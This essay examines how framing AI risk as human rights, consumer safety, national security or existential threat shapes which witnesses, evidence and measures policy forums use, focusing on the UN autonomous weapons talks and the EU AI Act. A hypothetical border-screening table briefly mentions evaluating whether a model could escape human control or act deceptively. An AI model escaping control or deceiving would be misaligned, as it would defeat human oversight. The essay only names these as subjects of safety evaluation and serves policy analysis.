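# How the framing of AI risk shapes what policy forums study

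## What is a risk frame, and how could it decide what gets studied?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will harm people, whether by accident, through misuse or because of how organisations deploy them. Governments discuss it in forums, which are bodies or series of meetings where officials hear evidence and set priorities. Over the past decade, officials in these forums have treated AI risk as a matter of human rights, consumer safety, national security or human survival. Each of these is a frame, a way of defining a problem that includes a view of what the harm is, who is responsible and what kind of remedy fits.

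Four forums have left long public records on AI risk. At the United Nations in Geneva, states have discussed since 2014 whether to restrict autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The European Union negotiated its general law on AI, the AI Act, between 2021 and 2024. A series of international AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and has since moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In the United States, congressional committees hold hearings where lawmakers question invited speakers about AI.

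The claim is that the choice of frame in these places affected the wording of speeches and may also have affected whom officials heard, what they measured and which harms nobody examined.

### How a frame works

The usual definition of a frame comes from communication research. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, held that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable than the rest. In his account, frames have four functions: they define a problem, diagnose its causes, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, in which journalists singled out civil wars abroad as problems, named communist rebels as their source, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, and a text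 need not include all four.

The best-known evidence that frames change decisions is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman describes. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About 72% chose the first. When the experimenters said instead that 400 people would die under the first programme, only 22% chose it. Opinion surveys on AIDS showed a similar reversal. Most respondents supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, but most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

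These results concern members of the public answering a short question with little other information. Diplomats and legislators have staff, months of preparation and fixed positions, and Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove it influenced anyone. Wording effects are therefore a weak explanation of what a treaty conference chooses to study. Entman's account of the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War is closer to what happens in a forum. Political leaders argued over whether to go to war at once or try sanctions first, and tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation. Journalists did not regard negotiation as newsworthy, so it gained few supporters, and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. Ordinary routines kept the option out of the debate without anyone having to change their mind.

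### Four frames for AI risk

Under the human rights frame, the harm is a violation of something a person is entitled to, such as privacy or equal treatment. EU law uses the term fundamental rights for the human rights that its Charter protects. The authority or company that uses the system is responsible, and the remedies are prohibitions, legal duties and a right to contest decisions. Under the consumer safety frame, the problem is a defective product and the manufacturer is responsible. The typical remedy is product safety regulation, which allows goods onto a market once they meet technical requirements, often written by standards bodies.

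The national security frame concerns hostile states and groups that might use AI to attack a country or overtake it. Officials who adopt it tend to favour export controls, secrecy and stronger capabilities for their own country. The existential risk frame concerns human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who adopt it focus mainly on the developers of the most capable systems, and propose tests before release or limits on development.

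The vocabularies differ enough for a computer to distinguish them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports groups of terms that occur together in AI policy texts. One group includes "protected class", "discrimination" and "equal opportunity"; another includes "threat evaluation", "vulnerability analysis" and "security posture". The separation is incomplete, since one of the security groups also includes "economic impact", and policy documents often mix frames.

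There are other frames besides these four. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found that people disagree about how developers create AI, whether it is a tool or something closer to a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. Only the last translates easily into a dispute about risk. They also describe "framing contests", in which professionals, users and journalists each promote a preferred frame while a technology is still unsettled.

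Governments outside the main AI powers may start from a different concern. According to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), almost all African national policies stress economic and social development. Where they mention dangers, these are mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses, although Kenya's strategy adds data colonialism and the power of large platforms. A comparison limited to four frames will tend to miss governments that mainly worry about being left without the technology.

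### From frame to measure

The proposed mechanism has five links. Officials who adopt a frame look for a legal basis and write a mandate to match it, which sets out what a forum may discuss and decide. The mandate guides their choice of experts. The experts bring the kinds of evidence their profession trusts, and officials turn some of that evidence into a measure. Harms that the measure does not capture then drop out of the discussion. No single theory covers the whole sequence, but there is existing research on each link.

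The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones study the link between frame and mandate. They distinguish a policy's image, which is how people understand and discuss it, from its venue, the institution with authority to decide. Cairney (2011) explains in *Punctuated Equilibrium* that a small circle of officials and interest groups can keep control of an issue by presenting it as solved, dull or technical, so that outsiders have little reason to join in. The excluded groups may respond by promoting a different image and taking the issue to a different venue. The new image gives another institution grounds to act, and its involvement brings in new participants, who draw more attention to the new image.

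In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones write that new legal theories promoted by the attorney general of one state, Mississippi, drove most of the action behind the settlement that cost the American tobacco industry hundreds of billions of dollars. They also note that institutions are both causes and products of policy. A body with a fixed mandate can recast whatever reaches it in its own terms, in which case the mandate determined the frame. Advocates also look for the setting that offers them the best prospects, as Pralle (2003) traced in Canadian forest campaigns in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*. An apparent effect of framing may therefore be due to mandates, money or outside events.

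A mandate matters more when time is short. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete. They wrote that arenas such as parliaments and newspapers have finite "carrying capacities". *Celebrity status* reproduces a summary from Geels and Penna (2015) in which a few problems achieve celebrity, professionals and activists keep a larger number alive, and most stay at the margins. A committee with one morning for a hearing cannot add a topic without shortening another. A government as a whole need not face the same limit, because it can open a second inquiry.

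One kind of frame can move an issue ahead of others. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, associated with the Copenhagen School of security studies, reserved the word "security" for questions of survival and asked how an issue comes to count as one. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes their answer, securitization, as a process in which speakers present an issue as an urgent matter of life and death and so move it beyond ordinary politics. The theory covers threats to the environment, the economy, society and the political order as well as military threats. The national security frame and the existential risk frame both make claims of this type, the first about the survival of a state and the second about the survival of humanity. If an audience accepts the claim, officials can more easily justify closed meetings and exceptional powers, and outsiders then find it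 harder to see the evidence or dispute it.

Haas (1992) argued in *Introduction* that when officials face a complex problem and do not know the consequences of their choices, they turn to what he called epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Members of such a network share values, beliefs about causes, a common policy project, and criteria for deciding what counts as sound knowledge in their field. They can help states work out their own interests by showing officials which aspects of a problem matter. The cases in the volume that Haas introduced include nuclear arms control, whaling and the protection of the ozone layer.

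Experts in a field share tests of validity, which shape the evidence they use. A human rights lawyer will cite statutes, judgments and documented individual cases. Engineers who write product standards prefer failure rates under specified conditions, and an intelligence analyst may rely on assessments that nobody can publish. Researchers who study extreme risks from AI often use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or how it behaves. The choice among these experts can therefore change what a forum learns, even if none of them is biased.

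Haas acknowledged that the distribution of power among states still limits such influence. One study in the volume, on economists after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters removed from day-to-day politics. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) criticized most later research for focusing too narrowly on groups of scientists. That criticism is relevant to AI, where military lawyers, standards engineers and company policy staff may form networks as cohesive as any scientific one.

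Those whom a forum invites to give evidence go by many titles, such as expert, panellist or participant. All of them are witnesses, and they fall into five categories:

- **Industry:** people who speak for companies that build, sell or use AI, or for their trade associations.
- **Academia:** researchers at universities and similar institutes.
- **Civil society:** charities, campaign groups, trade unions and other organisations outside government and business.
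- **Government:** officials, regulators, soldiers and representatives of other states.
- **Affected people:** those who have lived with the consequences of a system, or who stand to do so, and who speak from that experience.

These groups can overlap. A professor may advise a company, a think tank may depend on corporate donations, and affected people often reach a forum only through an organisation that speaks for them.

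A study of pollution clearly shows how some evidence becomes an official measure and what happens to the rest. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes people living beside refineries in Louisiana who suspected that emissions were making them ill. To get a broad picture of air quality, regulators took 24-hour samples every sixth day, and the state's limits for individual toxic gases were averages over eight hours or a year. Residents worried about the short peaks when a plant burned off gas or had an accident, so they used cheap devices known as buckets, which capture air over a few minutes. In 2001, activists reported benzene at 29 times the legal limit near one refinery. State officials rejected such comparisons because a sample of a few minutes cannot show that an average has exceeded its limit.

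The officials were right on the narrow point, but the two sides never argued about whether peaks do more damage to health than averages. The standard also helped the residents in one way, because laboratories analysed the bucket samples with the same federal method that regulators used, which gave the results some credibility. Shell began its own monitoring in the town of Norco in 2002, after residents there recorded high readings, but it also focused on long-term averages.

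A measure can exclude a question more thoroughly by fixing the unit of study. American and Canadian regulators assessed chlorinated chemicals one at a time and restricted a substance only after it was proven harmful. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a body that advises both governments, wanted them to treat thousands of these chemicals as a single class and make industry justify any exceptions. Under the regulators' approach, studies of individual substances went ahead, but nobody took responsibility for a systematic search for alternatives to chlorine. There were also far too many chlorinated compounds to test each one. The campaign for a phase-out faded in the mid-1990s. A 2001 treaty banned or restricted twelve chlorinated pollutants, but negotiators selected each on its own record.

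Frickel and colleagues use the term "undone science" for research that affected groups want but that no institution funds or carries out. They found that patients and fundraisers at a British breast cancer charity rarely tried to influence its research priorities, and that several thought it improper for lay people to do so. Putting affected groups on a forum's witness list may therefore change very little. Frickel and colleagues also interviewed 41 leading researchers and found that outside groups can stop research as well as demand it. Some scientists avoided experiments on primates for fear of animal rights activists, and others avoided trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation.

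Three of the four cases in the study come from health and environmental science, so its conclusions may not carry over to AI. Companies do a lot of AI research outside any public forum, so a topic missing from a hearing may be well studied in a laboratory.

### One model at a border

A hypothetical case shows how the links might fit together. A government buys access to a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task and that firms can build into many products. The model reads each traveller's documents and answers to questions at border posts, and flags some people for a second interview. Under each of the four frames, officials would probably proceed as follows.

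| Frame | Question | Likely witnesses | What they would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Does the screening discriminate, and can travellers contest it? | Equality lawyers, data protection authorities, migrants' organisations | Wrongful flags by nationality or ethnic origin; successful appeals |
| Consumer safety | Does the product perform as its supplier promised? | The supplier, standards engineers, testing laboratories | Errors against a technical standard; reported faults |
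| National security | Does it catch dangerous people, and could an adversary deceive it? | Border and intelligence agencies, contractors, security researchers | Threats missed; successful attacks in tests |
| Existential risk | Could the underlying model escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe? | AI developers, AI safety researchers | Results of evaluations for dangerous abilities and deception |

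Suppose a million travellers pass through in a month, and 100 of them carry forged papers. The model flags 10,000 people, including 90 of those 100. A security official can report a detection rate of 90%. An engineer can report that the model sorted 99% of travellers correctly, because it made 9,920 mistakes, flagging 9,910 honest people and missing ten with forged papers. If half of the honest people it flagged belong to a group that makes up a tenth of all travellers, a member of that group faces a wrongful flag about 5% of the time, against roughly 0.55% for everyone else, a ninefold difference.

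All three figures are correct and come from the same month of operation. But the system would meet a 99% accuracy requirement even if nobody had calculated the ninefold difference. To calculate it, an official would need data on travellers' origins, which ordinary product testing doesn't require. As in the Louisiana case, the legal requirement applies to an average, which doesn't show how the harm is distributed.

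People worried about existential risk would find the month's records nearly irrelevant. They would study the model itself, and would run much the same tests if the customer were a bank. Their subject would be the whole technology rather than one use of it, which is roughly the shift Greenpeace wanted for chlorine. Evaluators might discover a dangerous ability that no border agency would think to look for, but they might not learn that the screening singles out one group of travellers.

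All four counts would miss some consequences. For example, people who hear about the screening and choose a more dangerous route never appear in the system's records. Someone would have to find them, and a witness from among the affected people is most likely to suggest doing so.

### Comparisons that could test the claim

If frames have the effects these theories predict, the public record should show changes in who testifies, what evidence official documents cite and which measures officials adopt. A change in rhetoric with no change in any of these would count against the mechanism, as would a change in witnesses that made no difference to the evidence cited. No forum has run a controlled experiment on itself, so the test has to rest on four imperfect kinds of comparison.

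Comparing how two forums handle the same issue holds the technology constant. If diplomats and product regulators examine the same kind of system but ask for different evidence, the frame may explain the difference, but the forums will also differ in their members and legal powers. Following one forum over time removes part of that problem. The summits, for example, have changed theme from one meeting to the next. But the technology and the governments in office will also have changed, and a summit's host has wide freedom to choose both the theme and the guests.

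Comparing one committee under two frames gives tighter control, since the members, staff and procedures stay largely the same while the title of the hearing changes. Its weakness is that the chair often picks the title and the witnesses together, perhaps to serve an aim settled beforehand. The last comparison is of a single institute before and after a change of frame, such as the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The staff and technical methods carry over, and the institute's published evaluations show what it tested in each period. If the tests stayed the same under the new name, that would be evidence against the claim, while a change in the tests would support it strongly only if the institute's budget and its instructions from ministers had remained much the same.

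## What did the UN weapons talks examine once autonomous weapons became a question of the laws of war?

Governments first debated autonomous weapons as a separate topic at the United Nations in May 2013, when the Human Rights Council discussed a report by Christof Heyns. Heyns was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, formally the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. He asked all states to declare national moratoria on testing, producing, acquiring and using what he called lethal autonomous robotics until they had agreed on an international framework.

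He accepted that a machine would not kill out of panic, anger or a desire for revenge. But he doubted that it could recognise a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender, and he feared that governments would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own troops. He asked who would answer for an unlawful death, and warned that a government might turn such weapons on its own population. He also argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, however well they performed, because they have neither morality nor mortality.

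Heyns wanted the UN's human rights chief to convene a panel of specialists in law, robotics, computer science, military operations, diplomacy, conflict management, ethics and philosophy. The panel never met, but in November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold their own expert meeting in 2014.

The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts particular weapons in armed conflict, such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its full title refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". States add a protocol for each type of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. This rule, rather than the framing, may explain much of what the talks left out.

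The two bodies work with different law. Under human rights law, police officers may kill only as a last resort to protect life, and the state must justify each death. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters at almost any time unless they have surrendered or are too sick or badly wounded to fight. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. A weapon that attacked everyone it classified as an enemy fighter would nearly always violate human rights law in peacetime, but it might comply with humanitarian law in a war.

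### The experts of 2014 and the delegates who followed them

The agenda of the CCW (2014) expert meeting, held from 13 to 16 May, lists 17 experts in 18 speaking slots because the legal scholar Nils Melzer spoke twice. The speakers can be sorted into five groups by affiliation and topic, although some placements are debatable. For example, Paul Scharre, a think-tank analyst at the Center for a New American Security, spoke in a technical session.

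| Field | Speakers | Slots | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5 | 6 | Humanitarian law (three slots), responsibility, human rights, the legality of going to war |
| Robotics and computer science | 4 | 4 | The concept of autonomy, humanoid robots, the pros and cons of the weapons |
| Military affairs | 4 | 4 | Usefulness and limits in operations |
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | Relations between humans and machines, moral questions about military robots |
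| Defence policy and industry | 2 | 2 | Trends in existing weapons, applications of robotics |

The mix of disciplines is close to the one Heyns had requested for his own panel, so the move to a weapons treaty did not immediately exclude any field, but it did change how much time each subject received. Humanitarian law had three speakers and a three-hour session to itself, while ethics had two speakers and 90 minutes. Human rights law had one of 18 slots, filled by Heyns, in a session that also covered accountability and the right to use force.

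The list was otherwise narrow. It included nobody from a company and nobody invited to speak as a survivor of an attack. Heyns was the only speaker whose institution was outside Europe, the United States and Japan.

All 17 experts invited to speak at the meeting were men. Moyes (2014), in *Against gender discrimination in global policymaking*, reported that the organisers had suggested there were no suitable women, an explanation he called preposterous. Richard Moyes worked for Article 36, a British member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formed in 2013 to seek a ban. Qualified women had spoken at the campaign groups' own lunchtime events at the same meeting, and Sarah Knuckey of New York University had compiled a list of women writing or speaking on the subject. More than fifty men, including Peter Asaro, one of the 17 experts, pledged to refuse places on all-male panels.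 The organisers' choice of speakers is a simpler explanation for the omission than the legal framing, which cannot account for it because women were already working on the same questions within that framing.

In 2016 the parties replaced these informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite the group's name, most speakers are government delegates. States that are not parties, international organisations and civil society groups attend as observers. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, consulted the observers at a separate online meeting in January 2026, according to Acheson (2026), *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

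A wider range of countries took part in the talks as the range of disciplines narrowed. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by the campaign's monitoring team, found that 49 countries spoke at the March 2026 session, for themselves or for a group. Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke ten times or more. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a legally binding treaty, eight did not and five had declared no position. By the last morning of the final session, in September, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more. Supporters of a treaty could therefore make their case, although two of the three most frequent speakers in September opposed one.

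The parties also specified in the group's 2023 mandate that it should bring together legal, military and technological expertise. The mandate did not include ethics, which had its own session in 2014. When the parties discussed the next mandate in September 2026, Britain again asked for legal, military and technical expertise, and the United States proposed subgroups on specific legal or technical issues, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This matches Haas's account of uncertain officials consulting networks of professionals. Here the networks were military lawyers and defence technologists, and states that disagreed about a treaty mostly agreed on consulting them.

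### Five boxes of draft rules

From 2024 the group worked on a single draft, which the chair revised after each round of comments. The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has five numbered boxes. The parties had asked for "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty, and according to an opening note, no part of the text has consensus until the whole text does.

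Box I defines a lethal autonomous weapon system in the usual way, as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. A system still qualifies if a person sets the target parameters beforehand, or if the user intends only to damage objects or injure people. The definition excludes software that recommends targets to a human commander.

The group set out the legal basis in Box II. Humanitarian law governs all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future", and its duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, never on machines. Where no treaty applies, custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect civilians and combatants. This provision repeats the Martens Clause, which diplomats first adopted in 1899, and is one of the few places where the draft relies on anything like moral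 judgement.

Box III contains the prohibitions and the rules on human control. States may not use autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. They may not direct any autonomous weapon at civilians, or use one without being able to anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires. A lawyer could derive each of these prohibitions from rules that already apply to every weapon.

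The measures on human control give more operational detail. States "should" ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They would do this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, by preventing a system from significantly changing its own mission through machine learning during use, and by making sure it can be deactivated in time or can destroy itself. They should also confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Under the first measure, a responsible person must assess the legal obligations and give due regard to unspecified ethical considerations.

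Box IV covers a weapon's whole life, including the period before deployment. Under it, states should review whether a new system would break international law, and review it again after any modification with a significant impact on targeting or expected effects. They should also train operators, test the system, and take steps against unintended bias, including in data, and against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, asked the group to delete the word "significant" because a state could use it to avoid a second review. The campaign also noted that legal review is already a duty under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, so "should" understates the obligation.

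Box V covers responsibility. People and states remain accountable for their decisions because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States must investigate possible violations of humanitarian law and should provide understandable interfaces, written guidance and training.

The phrase "human rights" does not appear in the draft's five boxes. Several provisions refer to international law, "in particular" or "including" humanitarian law, so a lawyer could argue that human rights law also applies. But the draft contains no provision on policing, border control or the right of a victim's family to a remedy. Heyns had raised both the danger of domestic use and the problem of accountability in the same report, but the draft addresses only accountability.

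The draft has one line on testing, under which states should conduct "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". It does not specify a maximum error rate, a number of trials or an outside assessor, and it does not require states to publish results. One army could accept a system that mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one once in 10,000 encounters, another could accept one mistake in 100, and both could report that they had tested their systems. The exchange of information about legal reviews is voluntary, and subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

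Humanitarian law is part of the reason for this gap. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the commander knew, what military advantage the attack offered and who was nearby, so military lawyers do not normally express compliance as a failure rate. Product engineers start with such rates, as in the earlier example of border screening. Secrecy is another likely reason, because a published error rate would help an enemy. The legal framing also allowed more demanding language. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have charged with promoting the laws of war, reports in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft the chair circulated in July 2026 included testing in realistic and variable environments and required targeting functions to be adequately predictable and reliable.

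The group removed parts of the draft in its final session, which ended on 4 September 2026. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. France listed subjects that still needed work, including the technical characteristics of tests, the review of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its mission. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in a South Korean news magazine, described the loss of wording on human control and protection. The United States was more favourable, crediting the group with critical advances in explaining human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the group's report did not fully reflect its progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

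The definition of autonomous weapons also changed. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the talks, reports that the agreed version covers systems capable of causing death and excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and timing. The agreed version keeps human command, limits on the scale of operations, the ability to deactivate a system where feasible, and measures against bias.

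### Weapons aimed at people

The ICRC supported the July 2026 draft as a basis for negotiations. Its main objection, in the same paper, was that no provision prohibited autonomous weapons that target human beings. It proposed a ban on systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned such mines. Like these systems, a mine attacks whoever sets it off, without anyone deciding to attack that person.

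The ICRC gave three reasons. It could hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. The weapon could unlawfully kill wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, and it could break the rule against giving "no quarter", which forbids attacks meant to leave no survivors. A person who raises both hands, drops a rifle or falls unconscious becomes protected within seconds, and the weapon would have to recognise the change.

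Its second reason was that police and security forces might adopt the weapons once armies had them. The ICRC thought such use would probably be incompatible with the strict limits that human rights law sets on force. The third was that governments, armed groups and criminals might acquire, modify or misuse the weapons, as they had with other weapons.

The ICRC also objected to the removal of a limit on targets. Humanitarian law allows attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and on ordinary objects that become military targets because of their location, purpose or use. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time. An autonomous weapon that began its search while the bus was a lawful target might strike it after it had returned to civilian service. The ICRC wanted the group to restore a rule confining these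 weapons to objects that are military by nature. It cited the December 2025 text as an earlier version with that rule, but that text refers only to "military objects", which could mean either inherently military equipment or any lawful target. The second reading would include the bus while it carried soldiers.

These objections count against the idea that a frame simply hides a problem. The ICRC raised police use and human rights in the humanitarian law forum and proposed exact wording. Many delegations also knew the argument from Heyns's 2014 talk. But the convention gave them little reason to act on it, since it covers armed conflict and a state could reply that policing belonged elsewhere. After the final session, the ICRC noted that the group had reaffirmed general principles without agreeing on the content of new prohibitions or restrictions. A ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable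 effects also failed to reach the final text, though it had broad support and fell well within humanitarian law. The convention's focus on armed conflict therefore explains the silence on policing better than it explains the outcome as a whole.

### Accurate weapons and the argument from dignity

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, political scientists at German universities, argued in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that campaigners had weakened their own case by presenting these weapons mainly as indiscriminate. The objection that a machine cannot tell a civilian from a fighter is about current technology, so a government can answer it by paying for better sensors and software. If a system then distinguishes them more reliably than a frightened soldier, the objection no longer holds, and the system's accuracy may even become a reason to use it.

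They preferred to start from human dignity. On this view, it is wrong to reduce a person to data and leave the decision to kill to a process that cannot understand what a death means. Doing so wrongs soldiers as much as civilians, however accurate the weapon is.

The two frames also lead to different research. Suppose that in 100 attacks a human unit hits the wrong person five times and an autonomous system does so twice. Someone who cares about indiscriminate effects would see that the machine did better and ask for more trials to confirm the result. Someone who cares about dignity would ask whether a human had considered each target as a person in all 100 attacks. No accuracy test could answer that, so investigators would have to study how much time operators had, what they saw and whether they could refuse.

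Later statements by opponents of a treaty are consistent with the first half of this argument. In September 2026 Russia told the other parties that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce the negative effects of their use in the context of humanitarian law. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that autonomous functions could lower the danger to civilians if armies used them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Both governments answered the humanitarian objection on humanitarian grounds. But strategic interest is enough to explain their opposition, and they would probably have resisted a dignity argument too.

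The campaign had practical reasons for leading with the danger to civilians. Several of its founding organisations had helped to win the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, largely by documenting what those weapons did to civilians. Every military lawyer accepts the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, and the convention's title refers to indiscriminate effects. Dignity, by contrast, has no settled definition in the law of weapons. But the campaign never relied on the danger to civilians alone. In May 2014 Human Rights Watch, one of its leading members, published *Shaking the Foundations*, which argued that autonomous weapons would threaten the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. The coalition has since made "digital dehumanisation" one of its main themes.

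Critics of the dignity argument ask why death from an algorithm should be less dignified than death from an artillery shell whose crew never saw the victim. A harder objection is that if an accurate system killed fewer civilians, a ban based on dignity would lead to deaths the system could have prevented, and the ban's supporters would have to justify them. Supporters could reply that the comparison depends on trusting accuracy figures from tests that armies design and rarely publish, but this returns the debate to how well the weapons perform, which Rosert and Sauer wanted to avoid.

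In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in war. Such lasers can be very precise, but governments objected to the cruelty of the injury. The convention's mandate therefore did not rule out a ban based on what a weapon does to a soldier. A dignity argument in the autonomous weapons talks would have gone further than the 1995 protocol, because states would have had to accept that a way of killing can be wrong even when the victim is a lawful target and suffers no unusual injury.

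### Two days in New York

The UN General Assembly has also taken up the subject. Its mandate extends beyond armed conflict, and it can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In December 2024 it called for informal consultations, and states met in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. All UN members could attend, including the many that have never joined the CCW, along with the ICRC, campaign groups and researchers. Participants discussed humanitarian law, as the Geneva group does, but also human rights law, ethics and security, including the spread of the weapons to armed groups.

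The New York and Geneva talks are the nearest thing in the record to a controlled comparison, because they covered the same technology and involved many of the same governments. New York's wider remit did bring back subjects that the Geneva draft omitted. But the comparison is uneven, because the New York meeting lasted two days and had no power to negotiate, whereas the Geneva group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and had to produce a text acceptable to Russia and the United States. The New York consultations put human rights on the agenda but never reached the harder stage of negotiating wording about them.

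Few governments wanted to move the work there. Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and India warned against parallel sets of rules. South Africa, which wanted treaty negotiations to start in Geneva, also cautioned against moving the subject elsewhere, arguing that separate processes would deepen divisions. Japan stressed that the CCW includes the major military powers. These states valued a forum whose members possess the weapons more than one with a broader subject.

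The Assembly's votes also changed as governments did, while its rules stayed the same. In 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed the resolution that set up the consultations. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW parties to begin negotiations. The United States and Israel joined the opponents, and China abstained.

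### The mandate of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. By then, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states that supported negotiations based on the group's text, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported a dispute over the rights of observers. The dispute had become a way to delay the substantive talks, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

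States made incompatible proposals. The United States wanted a non-binding document, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It proposed a five-year timetable, with a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiations, without another round of discussion first.

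On Saturday 21 November the parties settled on a compromise. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and the final document instead instructs the group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when it must also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, under which the group only drew up elements of an instrument.

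States' explanations fall mostly within one legal argument. Russia held that existing humanitarian law applies in full, saw no convincing case for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. The United States wanted to clarify how existing rules apply and to share national practice. India asked for time and warned against stigmatising new technology, noting that states face different security conditions. Austria replied that humans must always remain in control, that varying national interpretations would undermine the law, and that another mandate merely to deliberate would resolve nothing. Panama proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat earlier discussions.

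France favoured negotiations but would accept a different mandate if consensus required it. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, wanted a binding treaty and was open to combining it with political commitments. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward", according to Jurist, a legal news service. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots criticised a diluted mandate that would delay a ban on weapons aimed at people.

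The new mandate is also more specific about the subject. The group is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons, explain how states can implement them, and consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. The ICRC can raise its proposed ban on weapons aimed at people as part of that last task. Police use has no obvious place in the mandate, and any party could object to adding it when the group meets again on 1 March 2027.

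## What did the European Union examine when it regulated AI as a product?

The EU's AI Act covers the police and border systems that the Geneva draft left out, but it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in 2024. They wanted it to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, but they wrote it as a law on placing goods on the market.

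### The treaty behind the product frame

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it power by treaty. Kaminski and Selbst point out in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that many legal questions now count as regulation of the single market, and that the EU justified the AI Act on this ground. The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions but gives them no power to pass laws. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets them legislate where differing national rules would obstruct trade. The Commission therefore argued that separate national laws on AI would divide the single market, and it put the protection of rights inside a common set of market rules. A second treaty article, on personal data, supports only a few provisions, chiefly limits on police use of face recognition and similar techniques.

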